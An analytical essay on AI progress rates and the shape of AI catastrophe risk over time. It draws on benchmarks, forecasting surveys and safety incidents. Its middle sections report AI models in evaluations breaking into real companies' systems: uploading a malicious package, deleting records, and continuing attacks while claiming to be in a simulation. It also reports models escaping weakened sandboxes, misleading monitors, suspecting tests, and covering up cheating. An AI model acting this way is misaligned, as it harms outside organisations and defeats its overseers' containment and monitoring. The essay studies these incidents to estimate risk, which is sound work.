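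Benchmarks may also be becoming too easy for the best models. By METR's measurement, Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of METR's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that the best models nearly complete can't show how much better the next one is, so progress may seem to slow when it hasn't.

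In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks benchmarks mislead in the opposite direction. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than common extrapolations had implied. Four months is a short period, and the length did still grow. But AI research includes a lot of messy work, such as deciding which experiment to run. If models improve more slowly at that work, doubling their progress on well-specified tasks will less than double what they add to research.

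Growth in computing power has not accelerated recently. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In Gan's simulation, compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over 18 months and makes research 2.8 times as fast. If it doubled every nine months, it would grow fourfold over the same period and make research twice as fast.

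| Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Almost twice as fast after April 2024, with a further rise above trend in 2026 |
| Length of tasks in METR's tests | 40 percent faster after October 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of the index, including internal models | 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 |
| Software efficiency | About sixfold a year, an average that can't show acceleration |
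| Computing power of AI chips sold | Steady doubling every nine months since 2024, slower than in 2023 |

AI capabilities have been improving at an accelerating rate, while the growth of computing power has not accelerated. This suggests that better methods are the cause, but it doesn't show whether people or AI found them. The best available evidence on that question is METR's judgment about Anthropic, and most of the basis for that judgment is secret.

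### How long might a takeoff last?

Cotra points out that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. If the pace doubles after every such advance, the next one takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on without end, for a total of one year.

She calls this extrapolation naive. If software improves sixfold a year, two years of progress at the old pace amount to about five doublings. Assuming AI already does all the research and β is 0.5, λ/β must be about 1.4 for the pace to double over those five doublings. That is above Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2 but well inside its range. People still lead most of Anthropic's research, so the calculation is more useful as a warning about what compounding could do than as a forecast.

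Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for such uncertainties by varying the ratio, the initial boost from automation and the distance to the physical limits of software. They estimated that a software-driven intelligence explosion has about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. These estimates are conditional on AI having fully automated AI research, so they are not probabilities for any particular calendar year.

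The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.5 years, which Gan uses, is also one point in a wide range. In its model, the length of a takeoff depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, the last stages can be very short even without more computing power. Otherwise, progress depends on getting more chips, and a takeoff can last years. METR's factor of 2 is consistent with either outcome, because it covers a period before full automation and research taste is hard to test with well-specified tasks.

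A wide spread of possible takeoff lengths smooths a forecast risk curve in much the same way as uncertainty about the starting date.

### Do slow organisations slow the danger?

Even very fast progress in AI research could change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. A hospital that buys a better model, for instance, must still change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

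They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. One reason is the "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks and Naam's complaint about benchmarks. If the most important decisions in research are open-ended, AI's weakness on them will limit how much research can speed up.

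Slow adoption would flatten some parts of the hazard curve more than others. The gradual loss of human skill and influence depends on how widely people use AI, so it would take longer, as would the danger from AI systems that run power grids or armies. But a model could escape during training, before anyone has adopted it, and a criminal group can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital can.

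AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products. Claude already takes part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development, so slow adoption by organisations gives little protection against the feedback that would raise step risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger for jobs and economic growth than for loss of control inside a laboratory. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and slow adoption would leave more time to build it.

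### From capability to hazard

METR's factor of 2 estimates v, the speed of progress in the formula for state and step risk. It doesn't measure the danger of taking a step or of keeping a given model in use, and none of the other measurements includes a hazard rate either.

Suppose the best score on the capability index rises by another 20 points over a year. The hazard rate would stay the same if it doesn't depend on capability in that range, but would rise 16-fold if it doubles with every 5 points. Benchmark scores are equally consistent with both possibilities.

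In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer's research can speed up greatly while its current models remain too weak to cause a catastrophe. How long that stays true depends on how capable models must be to become dangerous, which a trend in average scores cannot show.

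There are figures for how much compute goes to AI safety work, but none for how much that work lowers the hazard. Infobae reports that 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. In Gan's baseline, the share is 9 percent (5 of every 55 units of research compute). The comparison is rough because companies may define safety work differently. To estimate how much a month of safety work lowers the hazard, researchers would need to know how often models of different strengths attempt something dangerous and how often safeguards stop them.

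## What incidents and safety tests show so far

To turn measurements of capability into a hazard rate, researchers need to know what AI systems have done. As of December 2026, AI has not killed a tenth of humanity or permanently escaped human control, but it has played a part in many smaller incidents. Companies and governments have also run many safety tests. This evidence might show a bend in the hazard before any catastrophe occurs.

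### What follows from a clean record

If the hazard is a constant h a year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is e^(−hn). That chance is 5 percent when hn is 3, so n clean years rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any constant hazard above

3/n

The upper bound on the annual risk of catastrophe depends on when the count starts. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives four years without a catastrophe and a bound of 75 percent a year. Counting from 1956, when researchers held the first conference on artificial intelligence, gives 70 years and a bound of 4.3 percent. The second bound is tighter, but for most of those 70 years AI systems could not have caused a catastrophe. Ruling out a constant risk of 1 percent a year would take three centuries without a catastrophe.

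If the hazard is rising, a record without catastrophe limits only the cumulative hazard so far, which is probably below 3. If the hazard doubles every year, the coming year adds as much as all past years combined. The record alone therefore can't rule out a further 3, which would mean a 95 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. What is known about present AI systems gives good reasons to reject that figure.

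Years without a catastrophe slowly shift the odds between different shapes of the risk curve. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely: a steady hazard of 5 percent a year, and no hazard until some future system arrives. Four years without a catastrophe have an 82 percent chance under the first hypothesis and are certain under the second, so the probability of the second rises to 55 percent. After 20 such years it is 73 percent. These years are therefore evidence for late danger over steady danger, but they don't make permanent safety more likely relative to late danger.

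In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted weeks of deployment without major incidents as evidence that the risk was very low. Even in a few weeks, a widely used model does an enormous number of tasks. If a model completes a billion tasks without a catastrophe, the chance of one per task is probably below 3 in a billion, at least for tasks of the same kind.

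The weak point is inferring how a new model will behave from experience with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the earlier models would be a poor guide.

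### Borrowing a record from other events

Because AI's record is so short, a forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of past events that the arrival of advanced AI resembles in some way. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected several such classes, which gave starting estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The average was 0.03 percent or 4 percent, depending on the averaging method.

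The estimates vary so much because it is unclear what to count. One reference class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a figure of 50 percent. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average per species is 6 percent. Dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1 percent.

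His estimate from earlier inventions has the same problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so he uses a formula that starts from a prior belief and lowers the estimate with each harmless case. After N harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5/(N + 1)

Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 0.6 percent, corresponds to 81 threatening inventions, and his highest, 6 percent, to about seven broad categories of invention. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a different prior, would roughly double both. Freitas-Groff accepts that these figures depend heavily on the prior, as they must when the event has never happened.

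For some classes he estimates the risk over both the first 10 and the first 50 years. Converting his averages to cumulative hazard shows how much of the 50-year risk comes in the first decade.

| Reference class | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Share of hazard in the first 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% | 20% |
| A more intelligent species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 24% |
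| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.6% | 3.9% | 92% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 2.3% | 100% |

The shape of the risk curve depends on what a forecaster compares AI to. Comparing it to an asteroid gives a constant hazard, while comparing it to an invention gives something close to a single jump. These comparisons are therefore more useful for estimating the curve's height than its shape, and even for height Freitas-Groff calls them rough and offers them as a starting point. The estimates again depend heavily on the choice of event. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control run from 5 to 60 percent, far above his estimates for extinction.

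### Rising counts of smaller harms

Smaller harms happen often enough for a bend to show up in the data. The difficulty is that a count of incidents combines several quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × share that people detect and report

Only the first two describe the danger, and they can move separately.

Cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month,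 according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many of these cases.

Reports could have risen eightfold because attacks quadrupled and companies became twice as likely to notice and report them. A single flaw in widely used software can also lead to hundreds of reports. But the British agency's account suggests that attacks also increased, because it describes a change in how attackers work as well as in how many victims come forward.

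The same account suggests that attempts have increased more than the harm each one can do. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Attacks can still rise suddenly when AI improves smoothly, because many new targets become profitable at about the same time once an attack costs less than a typical victim is worth to the attacker. That would bend the hazard curve for cybercrime, but it wouldn't imply a similar bend for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

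Another problem is that a total that mixes attacks with other failures can't show whether attacks increased. In *AI #195*, Zvi describes a rising number of "cyber incidents" in one week of November 2026, most of which came with assurances that they weren't attacks. The explanations included overloaded systems and hurried software repairs. AI can indirectly cause such failures, since it now finds many of the flaws that companies rush to fix.

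For biological and chemical weapons, the available trend data measure what models can do. NDTV Profit reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute scored the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols involving dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals. On a ten-point scale, scores for bacteriology and virology passed a threshold of five during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine by 2026. Chemistry also passed the threshold by 2026 but scored lower.

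These scores don't depend on anyone reporting a crime, so they are cleaner evidence of change than incident counts, though scores close to ten leave little room to show further improvement. But a written protocol removes only one obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the wish to attack. Suppose five independent barriers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and AI raises that chance to 90 percent for one of them. The chance that all five fail rises ninefold, but only from 0.001 to 0.009 percent. The danger would grow much more if the same models also helped with the practical work.

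### Models that broke into real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during safety tests. In July, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. Among 141,006 runs, it found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In a later search, it found a fourth, from January.

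In each case the model's task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine, and the prompt stated that it had no internet access. A mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what followed in its September assessment:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
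- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. When researchers re-ran the episode, it usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

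Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its actions, researchers edited the transcript to make the signs of a real system clearer and ran the model again from that point. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures but now attributes them partly to misalignment, in the form of recklessness and a bias towards evidence that justified continuing.

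Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe others. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

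All these disclosures came within about three months. The apparent sharp bend is partly due to more searching, since Anthropic found its fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for seven months, only because the others had prompted a wider look. Improved model ability must also account for part of it. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which a model that loses track of a task after an hour could not have done.

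The rate of such incidents depends almost entirely on the denominator. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed no other incident as severe, which makes 7 runs in all, or 1 in 69 million. Neither rate measures how likely a model is to break in when it has the opportunity. The incidents were rare mainly because few runs provided that opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

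The chain of barriers depends on safeguards being independent of one another. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught them. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation, so the same faulty reasoning disabled two barriers at once.

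People disagree about how much these cases reveal about more dangerous systems. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of catastrophic forecasts see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Anthropic likewise found that its models pursued only the assigned task. Whether models have goals of their own affects how risk grows. If they are reckless only in pursuit of assigned tasks, the danger rises in proportion to the number and difficulty of those tasks, whereas a model with lasting goals of its own could become dangerous suddenly, once it could act on them.

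The break-ins at Anthropic look like step risk because they occurred in the company's pre-release tests. Criminals carried out the autumn attacks with models that were already available, so those attacks look like state risk.

### Less misbehaviour and more suspicion

A more capable model does not necessarily misbehave more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model works. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, a stronger model released a few months later, did so in 3.1 percent. In a simulated break-in, two other models newer than Mythos 5 also took harmful actions less often than it did, about 30 percent of the time.

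This is evidence against any account of risk in which the tendency to misbehave rises automatically with capability. It is weaker evidence of a steady decline, because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* reported in April that its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had taken reckless actions less often than earlier models. The tendency seems to vary a good deal between models.

A model that fails less often can still do more harm. Zvi adds that people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less, so its failures do more damage. Anthropic has said that its best-aligned model could also be the one whose failures are most dangerous. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is about thirteenfold, so the expected damage would be about the same if people gave the new model thirteen times as many opportunities to misbehave, or if each failure did thirteen times as much harm.

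Test results are harder to interpret when models suspect a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test scenarios but considers this possibility in 960 of them. If only the other 40 reliably indicate how it behaves in real use, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, instead of 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

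OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a case in which models that often reason about what a test is for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can rank models even when the failure rates they produce are wrong. The Anthropic break-ins show another problem, because the models treated the real world as a test and did real damage.

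Short tests miss some failures. In a November 2026 paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. None of Anthropic's audits before release had indicated misalignment as severe as in the break-ins. Very rare failures are even harder to detect. By the rule for clean records, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

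### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

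The reason a risk is low matters as much as how low it is. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, misaligned, and able to get past its safeguards, and that these conditions are independent. The table uses invented figures to compare two worlds that have the same risk today.

| Chance of each condition today | Risk today | Risk when the chance of sufficient capability reaches 90% |
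|---|---|---|
| Capable 0.1%, misaligned 30%, past safeguards 50% | 0.015% | 13.5% |
| 5.3% for each | 0.015% | 0.25% |

In the first scenario, the models' limited capability is almost the only thing keeping the risk down, and the risk grows 900-fold as they improve, compared with 17-fold in the second. METR's judgment places Anthropic closer to the first. If that is right, the hazard could be low today and still rise steeply later, and the rise would come sooner if AI keeps improving at the faster pace METR measured.

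Improvements in alignment and safeguards could prevent the rise, but they would have to come before the capability barrier fails. The sandbox results suggest such progress. The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. In a June progress report, METR (2026) thought that the models of the time would have great difficulty defeating monitoring. Yet in Anthropic's later test, Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, with no sign that the model was trying to conceal its actions.

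The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. That dependence is less worrying because METR did not simply endorse the company's reasoning.

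### Do small incidents predict large ones?

The most direct way to get from small incidents to large ones is to extrapolate. In many kinds of disaster, the frequency of events falls by a constant factor each time their size doubles, a pattern known as a power law. If incidents that kill at least 10 people happen once a year, then incidents that kill at least x people happen

(10/x)^a

times a year, where a measures how quickly large events become rarer. The result for 8 billion deaths depends almost entirely on a. It is one event in 800 million years if a is 1, one in 28,000 years if it is 0.5 and one in 170 years if it is 0.25. AI has caused far too few deadly incidents to distinguish between these values. Freitas-Groff tried several distributions on a record of critical AI incidents and got an average of 0.07 percent over 50 years, but he describes the fit as tenuous and poor.

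Extrapolation also assumes that large events are bigger versions of small ones. A wave of cyberattacks might grow, so the autumn's figures are relevant to the risk of $100 billion in damage. They are much less relevant to the risk of permanently losing control of AI, which requires abilities that ordinary criminals' tools don't have. Under the accumulative hypothesis, though, frequent attacks would also be dangerous because of the damage they leave behind.

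Incidents can make a catastrophe less likely if people learn from them, though the resulting fixes work best against failures that resemble earlier ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the changes the company made after the Hugging Face break-in. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment in which models use tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment. Anthropic has added tests that recreate its own incidents but expects that other gaps remain.

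How far an incident got is therefore more informative than how many there were. In Anthropic's four cases, containment failed and the models lacked restraint, but they did not hide what they had done or work with other agents. In the Hugging Face case, according to the Breakthrough Journal essay, agents also communicated covertly and covered up cheating. Both are among the abilities a model would need to escape human control, though these systems were still too limited to do so.

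## What forecasts for several dates imply about the curve

Incidents and safety tests are a poor guide to how often AI will cause a very large disaster, so most estimates of that risk rest on judgment. The judgment is usually a person's, though regular forecasts from AI models have also appeared since September 2026. A forecaster's estimates for several dates show how much risk they expect in each period between those dates.

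### From dates to rates

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability P₁ for an earlier date and P₂ for a later one. The average hazard rate she expects between the two dates is

average hazard = ln[(1 − P₁) ÷ (1 − P₂)] ÷ years between the dates

The Forecasting Research Institute produces two forecast series that cover several dates. The *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. Every week, each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

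On 10 September 2026, the median AIRO forecast of an AI catastrophe was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June, LEAP's median expert had given 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The AIRO forecasts imply a 99.53 percent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe to the end of 2030 and a 94 percent chance to the end of 2050. The natural logarithm of 99.53/94 is 0.057, and dividing it by the 20 years between those dates gives an average risk of 0.29 percent a year. The table shows the rate for each period, calculated the same way, with every date taken as the end of its year.

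| Period | AIRO models, hazard per year | LEAP experts, hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | Not asked separately |
| From then to 2030 | 0.14% | 0.07% (from June 2026) |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The AIRO forecasts imply that yearly risk is about twice as high from 2031 to 2050 as in the periods before and after. The experts' forecasts imply a nearly constant yearly risk. Both rates are averages over long periods, so they could hide a much sharper change. If all the AIRO risk between 2031 and 2050 fell in just two of those years, it would be 2.9 percent a year in those two. Even without this averaging, uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive would smooth out such a spike.

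The two groups answered slightly different questions. AIRO asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. A slow disaster could meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition includes a loss of human control that most people survive, which the AIRO models forecast separately. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 75 percent judgment in Gan's simulation.

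### How firm is the hump?

The difference in shape between the two series may come from rounding. If the median expert's "2 percent by 2050" is a rounded figure, it could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, the three hazard rates would be 0.07, 0.06 and 0.07 percent a year, which is nearly flat. At 2.5 percent, they would be 0.07, 0.11 and 0.05 percent, which is a clear hump. The LEAP medians are therefore too coarse to show which shape the experts have in mind.

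The AIRO hump is less sensitive. With the 2030 and 2100 forecasts unchanged, the 2050 forecast would have to be 4 percent instead of 6 for the hazard to be constant from 2031 onwards. But the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and the median changes quickly. When Harford wrote about AIRO, less than two weeks after the launch forecasts, the 2050 figure was already below 5 percent. If the forecasts for the other dates had stayed the same, the hazard would have been at most 0.23 percent a year before 2050 and at least 0.16 percent a year after it.

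The initial rise in AI hazard looks even less certain. The same models also forecast catastrophes from any cause, at 0.04, 1.1, 8.5 and 19 percent for the four dates. Subtracting the AI hazard from the total gives a rough estimate of the hazard from everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics: 0.03 percent in the first year, 0.18 percent a year from then to 2030, and about 0.1 percent a year after that. There is no obvious reason for those other dangers to become six times greater in the autumn of 2027. It is more likely that the models give unusually low answers to questions about the next 12 months. The AI hazard rises 14-fold at the same point, and if the wording accounts for a sixfold rise there too, the AI hazard itself only about doubles.

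A series of medians also may not match what any forecaster believes. Suppose three people each expect all the risk to come at a single moment. The first expects a 1 percent risk before 2030, the second a 6 percent risk in the 2040s, and the third a 12 percent risk after 2050. The median forecast is zero by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 6 percent by 2100. These medians imply a hazard that rises throughout the century, although each person expects a single jump.

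Individual curves would solve this problem, but they need assumptions too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that to turn answers about the timing of AI into a probability for each year, an analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment calls. The same choices arise for risk, because someone who gives figures for 2030 and 2050 has not given one for 2040.

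### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, covers both catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and 169 superforecasters and experts debated in teams and revised their estimates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for three dates. Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

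| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

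In three of the four rows, the hazard rises and then falls. The superforecasters' hazard of extinction instead keeps rising, and is nearly five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. This may be because, as one argument in the tournament went, millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. If an AI must overcome more obstacles to cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe, the hazard of extinction should peak later.

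The hump for catastrophe also disappears in a subset of the forecasters, so the shape of the curve evidently depends on whose answers one counts. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, since nobody could check the forecasts for decades. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the catastrophe hazard is 0.023 percent a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.028 percent afterwards. Among the top fifth of experts, it rises from 0.024 to 0.051 percent. These groups had only 16 and 5 members, and people who are good at predicting others' answers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI.

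The tournament's experts put the risk by 2050 at 5 percent, and four years later LEAP's experts put it at 2 percent. The two panels had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI improved.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence arises by 2070. These estimates come closer than the tournament's to describing the risk once transformative AI has arrived. The median superforecaster gave 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the median expert gave 6 percent and 7 percent.

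Those answers imply very different curves. The superforecasters put two thirds of the cumulative hazard after 2100, which implies that the danger persists long after the transition. The experts put only 15 percent of it there. The hazard implied by their answers falls from an average of 0.08 percent a year before 2100 to 0.01 percent a year in the century after, much as the "time of perils" hypothesis predicts.

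The contrast is tentative, because only 23 experts answered and their result depends on a difference of 1 percentage point. When the milestone was instead a year in which world output rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak, the experts gave 3 and 5 percent, which puts 41 percent of the hazard after 2100. The question also covered human extinction from any cause, so some of the later risk may come from dangers other than AI.

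### Why some surveys give much higher figures

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, seem far more alarmed. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Of the five most severe risks, "dangerous capabilities" had the highest chance, 21.5 percent, which is an average hazard of 4.8 percent a year. That is roughly 70 times the LEAP experts' rate for the years to 2030.

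The main reason is a much lower threshold. LEAP's event would kill more than 800 million people, while a million deaths are enough in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Disasters of that size are fairly common. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four pandemics in the past 100 years that each killed about a million people or more, after adjusting for population. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a decade is

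1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 = 33.5 percent

Deaths are also only one way to reach the threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Losses of more than $100 billion count, as does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If losses can add up over the five years, ordinary fraud might be enough. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow, though AI would cause only part of those losses.

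The way the question was asked may raise the figures further. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone with no idea what to expect might spread it evenly, giving 20 percent to the top level. The published results are also averages, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, whereas the LEAP figures are medians. The researchers describe their results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent threshold.

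The risks overlap as well. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Treating the 18 risks as independent would therefore count many of the same events several times. If each had a 10 percent chance, that calculation would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. It asks them about a severe outcome, usually without specifying a date. In one version of the question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent.

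In the latest round, the median rose to 10 percent and the average to 18.3 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The newest available results therefore reflect what researchers thought two years ago. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

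A probability without a date can't be turned into a hazard rate. A risk of 10 percent spread over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, while the same risk over a decade is about 1 percent a year. Some versions of AI Impacts' survey question gave no date, but a randomly chosen group of respondents was asked about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the medians for all the versions were 5 or 10 percent in 2023. Taken literally, this means the median researcher expects little risk after the first century, so the curve levels off. It could equally mean that respondents gave the same round number without thinking much about the period.

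The wording of a question affects answers about timing. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys, along with the selection of people unusually optimistic about their field. If a change of wording can move the forecast date by 56 years, a survey cannot place a bend in the risk curve very precisely.

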